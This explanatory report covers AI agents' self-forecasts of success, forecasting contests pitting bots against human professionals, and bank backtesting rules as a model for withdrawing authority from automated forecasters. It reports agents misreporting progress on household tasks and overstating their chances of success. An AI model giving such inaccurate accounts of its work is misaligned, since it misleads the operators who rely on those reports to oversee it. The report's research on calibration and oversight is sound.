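Changing a moves all the forecasts up or down, and changing b spreads them out or squeezes them together. Adjusting the forecasts this way reduced the expected calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. The bug search had an error of 0.30 and cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary reviews.

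Both numbers matter. If an operator only lowered GPT's forecasts, dividing the odds by five would turn the average forecast of 73% into the true success rate of 35%, but it would also turn 90% into 64%. That is probably still too high, because GPT's confident forecasts came true only a little more often than its doubtful ones. A small b pulls all the corrected forecasts toward 35%. They are then well calibrated, but the AUROC is still 0.58 because the correction doesn't change their order. The operator also has to fit the formula on earlier tasks and check it on later ones.

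Consulting several models did not prevent wrong predictions in this experiment. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction about success for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When instructed to find bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### A game of nine contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, and more capable models made better forecasts only in the Claude family.

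The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. In each game, a model received offers of nine programming contracts, one after another. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and gained $1 if the code passed every test or lost $1 if it didn't. If it declined, it neither gained nor lost money and was not told whether it would have succeeded. The model could see all earlier offers, results and profits, and its instructions included a warning that past failures were a sign of overconfidence.

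Half the contracts were solvable. The researchers had found 271 tasks that every model they first tested could solve and 193 that none could. They arranged these in all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine offers. The average profit per offer was therefore

0.5 × (share of solvable tasks accepted) − 0.5 × (share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would make nothing on average, and one that always predicted correctly which tasks it could solve would make $0.50 per offer.

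GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate as the game went on, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the contracts from the fifth offer on, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it became more selective without getting better at distinguishing the tasks it could solve from those it couldn't. A model that declines some contracts can profit from even moderate discrimination. For example, a model that accepted 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones would earn $0.20 per offer.

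The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. But every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even though each model could do only half the tasks.

Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the models' decisions matched their stated forecasts. They grouped the offers by the model's profit so far and looked in each group for a cut-off in the forecast chance of success. The models nearly always accepted contracts above the cut-off and declined those below it. The cut-offs also showed risk aversion. For example, a model that is indifferent to an 80% chance of winning a dollar and a 20% chance of losing one weighs the loss four times as heavily as the gain, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. This caution partly offset the models' overconfidence. Their choices were fairly rational given their forecasts, and they lost money mainly because those forecasts were too high.

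"Rational" is a weak standard here, because any consistent cut-off between 0% and 100% fits some agent that prefers more money to less. The contract game also kept the stakes fixed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong exam answer and found that models kept answering almost every question. A model can therefore follow a consistent cut-off and still fail to raise it when the penalty for mistakes rises. The contract game also ran with hidden reasoning switched off, so that models couldn't solve a task before forecasting whether they would succeed.

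### When warning signs appear

Operators want to detect a failing run early, before it wastes money or does damage. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) examined when in a run an agent's confidence becomes informative. Five open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, used web searches to answer 646 difficult questions and stated their confidence at every step. On the last step, the average AUROC was 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and every measure based on the models' word probabilities scored 0.60 or lower, and 90% of the way through, they were all still below 0.70.

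Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing their approach during a run. On one set of questions, agents explicitly switched approach at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 switches per run. An agent's confidence in a lead it later abandons is a weak guide to whether its final answer is correct. After the last switch, the relation between confidence and correctness grew steadily stronger.

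The late forecasts ranked answers well but were still too high. Average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, while the agents answered about 31% of the questions correctly.

Warnings of failure came earlier in command-line work. Three of the models also attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and their forecasts halfway through had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. Agents switched approach less often there, perhaps because commands change files and early mistakes persist. The final AUROC was 0.79 to 0.87, far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for ordinary reviews of finished patches. The Terminal-Bench agents may have predicted better because they had seen the output of their own commands, whereas the patch reviewers couldn't run anything.

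Li and colleagues compared two ways of acting on low confidence. One paused the agent mid-run to reflect and replan. The other let it finish, then restarted the whole task if its final confidence was below 90%. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models tested and on all three sets of questions. Restarting suits work that has no lasting effects, such as research to find the online shop a new supplier, but it can't undo a price change that customers have already seen.

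In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a forecast after every tool call on 499 software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved, which at first helped their forecasts distinguish successes from failures, but it also rose slowly on tasks they later failed. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others.

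In the most recent study, *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues tested eight multimodal models, which work from images as well as text, on simulated household tasks. The researchers sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress without an error message. The models forecast the final result more accurately as the work went on, but increasingly overestimated how much they had already done. They often reported progress when nothing had changed, missed the loss of earlier progress, and became more confident after such mistakes. An operator who wants to know how far an agent has got should therefore check the state of the work directly.

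### Running out of budget

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents can tell that they are about to run out of money, time or computation. They recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and simulated warehouse management. They then replayed each run to the same model one turn at a time. At every turn, the model either gave a range for the budget it still needed or declared the task impossible.

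In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. In runs that failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even these late warnings had some value. Stopping a run at the first "impossible" saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens (the units of text that models process) spent on failed runs, but it also lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether the savings justify the lost successes depends on the value of the work. Suppose the shop makes 100 runs at €10 each and half of them fail. Saving half of the €500 spent on failures gains €250, but losing three successes worth €300 each costs €900. In that case, the operator would do better to have a person look at the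 run when the agent reports "impossible".

Models' success rates correlated only weakly, at about 0.35, with how well they judged feasibility. An agent that does its job well may still forecast its costs poorly, so the operator needs to score the two separately.

### Search tools and code tools

The tools an agent uses can also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, either a web search tool or a program that runs code. They compared its confidence with and without the tool on questions it got wrong both times.

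| Questions | Tool | Confidence when wrong, without the tool | Confidence when wrong, after training with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (NQ) | Search | 88% | 95% |
| Multi-step knowledge (HotpotQA) | Search | 86% | 97% |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | Code | 97% | 87% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | Code | 97% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Search results are noisy and can make a wrong answer look well supported, while a program either produces the expected result or doesn't. The two tools were tested on different questions, though, so the kind of question may account for part of the effect. Even with code, the model was nearly 90% confident in its wrong answers. Removing search would give up a large gain in accuracy, so an operator could instead fit separate corrections for work that relies on search and work that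 the agent can test.

### When decisions don't follow the stated probability

Correcting an agent's forecasts won't correct its decisions if something else drives them. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, August 2026) tested twelve models on events that nobody could reliably predict, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline to answer. They gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54% of the time when they also saw a panel of market indicators, even though the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

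Whether the panel's figures were real or invented made little difference to how often the models answered. In a related test, they answered 37.6% of the time with a full panel of real figures, 36.8% with invented ones, and 24.5% when they saw less data. Four models never answered, three nearly always did, and three Claude models accounted for most of the change.

The 48-point figure should be read with care because Aggarwal counted any probability, even 52%, as a commitment. If only answers at least 15 points from 50% are counted, the commitment rate with the full panel was 7.5%. Many of the commitments were therefore close to 50%, and giving such an answer isn't obviously a mistake. The questions were also about outside events, not the agent's own success. But the experiment still shows that an audit of stated probabilities can miss a large change in what agents choose to do.

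The models did better when instructed to first classify whether the question was knowable, answering only 10.2% of the time. An equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent left the rate at 47.6%.

Agents can also ask for help too often. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), all seven models sometimes consulted an expert when doing so guaranteed a lower score. When consulting carried the largest penalty, the rates ranged from 21% to 94%. If the operator leaves the decision to escalate entirely to the agent, the agent may escalate too often or too rarely. It is safer for the operator to apply its own cut-off to the corrected forecasts and lower it only when mistakes would do little harm.

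### Training on realized outcomes

Developers can also train an agent to forecast better. In October 2026, Hathidara rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, according to whether each attempt eventually succeeded. If c is the confidence stated at a step and Y is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, one version of the reward for that step was

1 − (c − Y)² + 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) + 0.2 if the confidence is in the right format

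The first part is one minus the Brier loss. In live training on simulated household tasks, the model attempted each task six times. Training then reinforced the attempts that succeeded and the steps whose reward exceeded the task's average.

The middle term keeps confidence away from 0% and 100%, but it also makes honest forecasts score slightly lower than forecasts shifted toward 50%. A model that believes its chance of success is p scores best by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4, which turns a belief of 5% into a forecast of 18%. This may explain why the trained model's average confidence was 16%, although only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Two other versions rewarded differences between forecasts instead, and their average confidence was about 8%.

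Across the four versions Hathidara tested, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.25 to about 0.05. Most of that improvement came from learning how rarely steps led to success, since always forecasting the overall success rate would also have given a Brier score of about 0.05. Discrimination improved less, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The model still completed about 20% of its tasks, so the better forecasts didn't reduce its success rate.

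On these household tasks, training mainly improved the model's ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones. Hathidara found no reliable gain in its ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. An operator could therefore use such forecasts to decide which tasks to give to a person, but not to pick the best of several attempts.

Hathidara also trained the model on recorded runs. Step count and output length alone matched or beat its confidence at predicting success in two of the three environments. But its confidence added information beyond those two measures. With their effect statistically removed, it still had an AUROC of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's confidence was close to chance.

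On one of the recorded sets, six rewards gave similar AUROCs, from 0.82 to 0.88, even though one of the rewards was improper. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it can't show whether the improper reward made them too extreme.

Xuan and colleagues faced a different problem when they trained agents to search and to state their confidence. If the reward is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier loss, a correct answer given with zero confidence earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer given with zero confidence. They wanted correct answers always to earn more, so their reward for confidence q was

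correct answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

This reduced calibration error by up to 68% relative to the comparison methods and raised AUROC by up to 17%. The rule is proper only if its two weights, β₁ and β₂, are equal. If β₂ were twice β₁, an agent that believed it had a 60% chance of being right would do best to state 43%.

Training doesn't always carry over to new tasks. Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether a puzzle was still feasible, and its accuracy rose from 26% to about 90%. Even after further training, its budget ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. On a different kind of task, trained models scored 17% to 36% of what they had scored on the original one.

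### Routing work to human review

Self-forecasts are more useful for ranking work than for approving it automatically. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that analyze code, where uncorrected confidence can help choose what to review first but is unsafe as a fixed threshold for automation. In the ordinary reviews that Kaddour and colleagues studied, 72% of the failed patches had been given at least a 70% chance of success, so accepting every patch at or above that threshold would have let most of the failures through.

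How much ranking helps depends on how well the forecasts discriminate between good and faulty changes. Suppose the shop's agent makes 100 changes, 30 of them are faulty, and the engineers have time to check the 30 with the lowest forecasts. The table shows roughly how many faulty changes they would catch if the forecasts for good and faulty changes followed bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Faulty changes caught, out of 30 | Where researchers measured this AUROC |
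|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 | No discrimination, as with a random choice |
| 0.55 | 10 | Claude Opus 4.5 reviewing finished patches |
| 0.64 | 13 | The same model after looking for bugs |
| 0.85 | 20 | Final confidence on research questions |

At 0.55, the forecasts are little better than choosing which changes to check at random. At 0.85, they help the engineers find twice as many faulty changes in the same time, but ten still get through. The engineers should therefore also check every change that could do serious harm, whatever its forecast.

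The operator should use an outside record to correct an agent's forecasts whenever it has enough resolved cases of the same kind from the same version of the agent. People need a similar correction. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes earlier research in which people predicting their own conduct set aside past failures, while observers relied more on past experience and made less optimistic predictions. For a new agent, the operator can start with the success rate of similar agents on similar work and give weight to the agent's own forecasts only as they prove informative.

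Corrected forecasts should be tested on later tasks against a constant forecast of the agent's success rate. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports Brier scores, where lower is better, for a 14-billion-parameter coding model on three kinds of task. Recalibrated word probabilities scored 0.22, 0.20 and 0.25, almost the same as a constant forecast of the success rate would have. A method that read the model's internal representations scored 0.16, 0.14 and 0.22. An operator with access to the model's internals may therefore get better forecasts from them than from its usual outputs. A separate judge can also help. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a supervising layer decided what work to do next, and its judgments of that work were more reliable than the workers' own confidence.

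### What benchmark tasks leave out

All of these experiments used tasks with a definite end and a fixed test. The runs that Kaddour and colleagues graded took up to about fifteen minutes and either passed or failed. A plan to win back lost customers might take a year, and the people involved might disagree about whether it had worked. Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence may differ where success is ambiguous or subjective.

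The researchers also chose the tasks, whereas a planner chooses among its own ideas. Choosing the plan with the highest forecast favors overestimates, even if the forecasts are right on average. Suppose an agent considers ten plans that each have a 50% chance of success, and its forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. The highest forecast will average about 73%. An agent that looked perfectly calibrated on assigned tasks would therefore be about 23 points too optimistic about the plans it selected. To measure this bias, the operator has to score the forecasts for selected plans separately.

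The agents in these studies also could not gain or lose authority over real systems through their forecasts. The contract game came closest, but its dollars existed only in the prompt. And testing whether code works doesn't measure any damage the agent caused while working on it.

For a long plan, an operator can ask the agent to forecast early results, such as the number of orders after two weeks, and score those forecasts while the plan is still running. But the agent could forecast every early result correctly and still miss the reason the plan fails, if nobody thought to ask about it.

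## What forecasting contests show about AI track records

The longest public records of AI forecasts come from contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions about events they can't influence, such as elections, share prices and car deliveries. The AI systems, usually called bots, combine language models with news searches and other software. Bots only forecast, so the contests don't test how well a planner chooses actions.

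### How contests make forecasts comparable

Much of the method comes from studies of people. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that they did little better than simple rules such as assuming no change. He could show this because he had made them give probabilities for outcomes defined in advance, rather than say that something "might well happen". He later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which scored thousands of volunteers in a tournament that began in 2011. Each year it labeled about the top 2% "superforecasters" and checked them on the next year's questions. Most stayed near the top, which luck alone wouldn't explain. *Not So Fast*, a 2026 post by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, cites its trials as evidence that teams consistently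 beat individuals, so a record should also show who worked together.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs FutureEval, a contest for bots. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Each question had written criteria for resolving it, and all the outcomes were due by May. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots.

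Even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, so Metaculus scores forecasters against each other. For two teams and a yes-or-no question,

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome ÷ Pros' probability for it)

If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the Pros give it 75%, and it happens, the bots score −22. This is the difference between the teams' logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100.

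A contest also needs a rule for skipped questions. Metaculus ranks bots by their total score instead of their average. One bot's average was high enough for the top five, but it finished 41st because it answered only 51 questions. ForecastBench, the other main contest, replaces missing forecasts with 50% and ranks only those who answer at least 95% of the questions.

The software around a language model also affects its forecasting record. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the five best bots in an autumn 2025 contest beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question.

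### Bots and professionals at the end of 2026

From May to August 2026, the Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. The table shows the bot team's score in each season when Pros took part.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% range |
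|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1, calculated from the p-value |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability, in relative terms, than the Pros did. A score of −0.3 means 0.3% less. The gap has narrowed far too much since mid-2025 for luck to explain it, but the summer result is consistent with a modest lead for either side.

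Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. Combining bots helps only if the bots are good. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros, so an operator shouldn't expect a reliable forecast from averaging many weak agents.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, although bots can't win its prizes (Metaculus, 2026). On August 20, 2026, they held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won (Agence France-Presse, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026).

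De Neufville, who works with a company that enters bots, compares bots' contest rankings to exhibition results. One reason to be cautious about these rankings is that many human entrants answer few questions. In summer 2025, a Metaculus bot came 37th of 551 entrants, but only 51 of them had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 37th among those 51.

### Parity on ForecastBench

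Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions, half generated from data such as share prices and half taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, but its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from theirs (p = 0.41).

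The human side of this comparison is old and small. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the contest's data, found that it rests on 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their data questions had resolved. The AI systems had answered up to 3,076 market questions, none of them the same as the humans' 57. The comparison therefore depends on a correction for difficulty, which subtracts the Brier score of the market price from each forecaster's score:

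| Forecaster | Adjusted score on market questions | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |

Lower is better, and zero matches the market. The lead of about 0.005 is small compared with the uncertainty in either score.

Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, though it sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until those results are available, FutureEval is better evidence for parity, because its bots and Pros answered the same questions at about the same time.

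### Forecasts that are too cautious

Agents are usually overconfident about their own work, but some are underconfident about world events. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes an audit of 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent using Claude Opus 4.6. One question was whether New York's 2025 mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. The agent estimated 1.34 million from primary turnout, but dismissed this calculation as unstable and forecast a 25% chance. More than two million people voted. The agent also gave a UN ceasefire resolution an 8% chance after correctly identifying how it might pass.

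These cases don't show how common the fault is. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a thousand events an 8% chance each, about 80 will still happen, and those forecasts will be among its worst. The mismatch between the agent's reasoning and its answer is stronger evidence of a fault. The audit also found an error in the other direction, an 85% forecast that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8%, when it fell by about 5%.

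An operator who corrects an agent's forecasts should therefore use separate corrections for outside events and for the agent's own tasks. A correction that lowers the agent's confidence in its own code could make a cautious forecast about customer demand even worse.

### Answers that leak into old questions

Testing forecasters on past events is quick because the outcomes are already available, but the answers can leak. Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In feature leakage, the system receives information from after the forecast date, for example through a search result. In parametric leakage, the model learned the outcome in training. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced ForecastBench, cites a test whose questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. GPT-4o's training data extended past that period, so ForecastBench uses questions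 that are still open.

Telling a model to ignore outcomes it already knows doesn't stop that knowledge from affecting its forecasts. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the outcomes.

Even a small leak can make a system appear to beat human forecasters. In another test that Metaculus reviews, a system called AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 on past questions, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers detected leaks in 1.65% of its search results. Leaks that gave away the answers to 3% of questions of average difficulty would lower a score of 0.111 to 0.108.

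The online shop faces the same risk if it tests an agent on last year's software changes. Later versions of the code show which changes the engineers reversed, and incident reports give the reasons. The operator should restrict the agent to files from before each change and use a model whose training data ended before that change. The operator could instead record forecasts for new changes, which is slower but safer.

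### Questions that share an outcome

When one outage causes ten failures, they count as one. Looser connections between forecasts also reduce the evidence. If r is the average correlation between the scores on any two questions, then for an average score

effective number of questions = n/(1 + (n − 1) × r)

A hundred software changes that have a correlation of only 0.05 with one another give as much evidence as about 17 independent ones. Changes that go live during the same holiday rush could easily be that correlated.

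*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters over 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket, a prediction market. The superforecasters had given the Democrats a higher chance than Polymarket did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and the Democrats won all four. Those races account for about four-fifths of the superforecasters' lead. If a national swing helped the Democrats in all of them, the lead may reflect one good judgment instead of four.

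The calculation also provisionally counted Alaska as a Democratic win. If the Republican won instead, the superforecasters' score would rise to 0.108 and Polymarket's to 0.130, so this one race could change either score by more than the difference between the two.

### Rankings that rest on a few surprises

In spring 2026, the Pros made the better forecast on 64% of the questions they shared with the bots, but the average scores were almost equal because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A few large differences affected the average more than they would have affected a count of wins.

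If the bots give an event 15%, the Pros give it 3%, and it happens, the bots gain 161 points on that question. This raises their average over 99 questions by 1.6 points, which is more than the gap in spring. Ordinary software errors can have a similar effect. Metaculus describes a successful bot that lost 80 points on one question because it confused the units.

An operator should keep such cases, because rare surprises often do the most damage, and recalculate the ranking with each question left out in turn. If removing one question changes which agent comes first, the record is too short to justify giving either agent more authority.

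A smaller gap takes more questions to detect. Given how much the scores varied in each season, about 35 questions would be enough to detect a gap like the one in mid-2025 four times out of five. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points, as in spring 2026, would take about 1,650.

### Help from the market price

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a good score may come largely from that price. Dominus tested 527 forecasters and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price. After a correction for multiple tests, none did significantly better.

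The contest's own baseline models did much better when given the price. Their median score rose from 51.5 to 68.1 on an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50, but copying the price would have scored 70.9. An agent that sees the engineers' estimate before making its own forecast should likewise get credit only for improving on that estimate.

The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts stayed the same. Dominus attributes the fall to the scale, which depends on the difficulty of all the market questions resolved so far. An operator who required a score of 80 to keep authority would have restricted the superforecasters because other forecasters' questions got harder.

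### From events to the effects of actions

A forecaster's contest record may not carry over to a new subject. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one.

Forecasting the result of an action adds another difficulty because it means answering a conditional question. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to a year later thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a new test.

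An accurate conditional forecast can still be a poor guide to action. If the shop offers discounts only when sales are slow, a forecast of low sales in discount weeks will be right, even though each discount increases sales. The operator needs to know how sales would differ with and without the discount in the same week. To measure skill at forecasting such effects, the Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. This lets them measure the effect of a decision exactly, but in a world much simpler than the real one.

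Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *No Note Is an Island*, tested forecasts about real policy changes to a feature of the Chinese social network Weibo that lets users add corrections to posts. Between 2023 and 2025, Weibo changed the feature's rules or documentation five times, for instance by paying for approved corrections. For each change, the researchers asked whether each of four measures of activity would increase, decrease or change little in the first two weeks and in days 29 to 90, making 40 questions. They defined these outcomes relative to a statistical estimate of activity without the new policy.

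| Forecaster | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.7% |
| Twelve people familiar with the feature, on average | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 39.2% |

Always answering "increase" would have scored 40%, so GPT-6-Astra did well. But the 40 questions are far from independent. For the first policy, seven of the eight correct answers were "increase", so a forecaster could get seven right just by guessing that activity would rise. If answers about the same policy had a correlation of 0.3, the 40 questions would carry about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the 95% range for GPT-6-Astra's score would be roughly 41% to 92%, which includes the human average.

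The policies were also in the past, so some models may have learned about the results in training, even though they received no later figures. Fan and colleagues don't claim that the policies caused the changes, since other things happened on Weibo at the same time. In a related test, models helped set up simulations of daily activity. The simulations' average correlation with the actual figures ranged from −0.10 to 0.16, so even a model that predicts the right direction may be little help in deciding how many staff to schedule on a particular day.

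Randomized experiments give clearer answers about causes. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict how participants would respond in 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. They reported the results in a 2024 preprint, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, which *Nature* published in 2026. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that couldn't have been in its training data, which is strong evidence that leakage doesn't explain the result. But a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes were right, since doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged. Survey answers are also much easier to observe than the results of a business plan.

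### A contest for planners

There is still no long public record of automated planners forecasting the effects of their own plans, carrying out those plans and having someone else judge the results. The bots in contests forecast events they don't control, and the models in the Weibo study forecast the effects of other people's decisions.

An operator could start such a record with randomized trials. Before the shop tests a new checkout page on half its customers, the agent, a second agent and the engineers could each give a sealed forecast of the difference in sales between the two halves. The half that keeps the old page would show what happens without the change. If the shop kept these forecasts in its register and published every entry, outsiders could check the record.

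If the scores varied as much as those on Metaculus, it would take about four months at two trials a week to detect a gap between the agent and the engineers as large as the one in mid-2025, and about sixteen years to detect one as small as the gap in spring 2026.

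## How bank regulators penalise risk models that fail too often

Since the late 1990s, bank regulators have counted the forecast failures of automated risk models and relied less on those that fail too often. Each trading day, a bank's model forecasts how much the bank could lose on the shares, bonds and other assets it trades. If losses exceed the forecast too often, the bank must hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. In serious cases, the bank must calculate its capital requirement with a standard formula instead of the model.

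The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of regulators whose standards take effect once a country adopts them. Banks use the models to limit the risks that traders take and to price the capital that a trade ties up. The models aren't planners, because people or other software choose the trades. A model that fails too often can lose its influence on the bank's capital requirement. That influence matters to the bank because a forecast that understates the risk saves it money.

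### What counts as a failure

The forecast is a value-at-risk (VaR), a loss that the bank should exceed only with a small, stated probability. A one-day 99% VaR of €10 million means that, according to the model, the bank has a 1% chance of losing more than €10 million by the end of the next trading day. A day with a larger loss is an exception. An accurate model should have exceptions on 1% of days, or 2.5 in a year of 250 trading days.

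The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out the original scheme. Every quarter, the bank counted its exceptions over the past twelve months. The capital was meant to cover losses over ten days, but the count used one-day forecasts because the model assumed that the bank's holdings stayed the same, and holdings can change a great deal in ten days. One-day forecasts also gave 250 separate results a year instead of 25.

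Under the current standard, in the backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a day counts as an exception if either the forecast or the result is missing. The bank must calculate each day's result in two ways. The actual result includes trades made during the day, while the hypothetical result is what the bank would have gained or lost by keeping the previous evening's holdings. The bank counts exceptions separately for each result and uses the larger number, so six actual and four hypothetical exceptions count as six.

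The hypothetical result is the cleaner test because VaR forecasts assume unchanged holdings. But the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* points out that actual results can show when a correctly calculated VaR misses some of the volatility of trading. Both results now exclude fees and commissions, a steady income that the Committee warned in 1996 could hide a fault in the model.

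### Why the Committee rejected a single limit

If exceptions are independent, the chance that an accurate model has exactly k of them in 250 days is

C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The Committee used this formula to work out how often different limits would give the wrong answer. In the table, coverage is the share of days on which losses stay within the model's VaR.

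| Reject the model at | Accurate model rejected | Model with 98% coverage accepted | Model with 97% coverage accepted | Model with 95% coverage accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

A model with 97% coverage averages 7.5 exceptions a year, but a test that rejects models at seven or more exceptions misses it 37.5% of the time. Lowering the threshold to five catches most such models but rejects about one accurate model in nine every year. The difference between 97% and 99% coverage matters because, if daily results follow a bell curve, the 99% VaR is nearly 25% larger than the 97% VaR.

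Any single limit on exceptions would either penalise too many accurate models or miss too many inaccurate ones, so the Basel Committee set up three zones. A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone and incurs no penalty. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, which the current rules call amber, and ten or more put it in the red zone. A model with 97% coverage is only 1.6 times as likely as an accurate one to produce five exceptions, but more than 140 times as likely to produce nine, so it makes sense for the penalty to grow with the count.

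Under the 1996 framework, the supervisor raises the capital requirement of a bank in the yellow zone unless the bank can show that its model is sound, for example by explaining each exception and breaking down the results by trading unit. The penalty should apply if the cause was an error, such as a computer dividing by 250 instead of 225, but a sudden rise in market volatility may not mean that the model needs redesigning. In the red zone the penalty is automatic, except in the narrow case of a major upheaval in financial markets.

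Even an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of entering the yellow zone each year, and a 68% chance of entering it at least once in ten years. The Committee accepted this because the first penalty is moderate and the bank can contest it.

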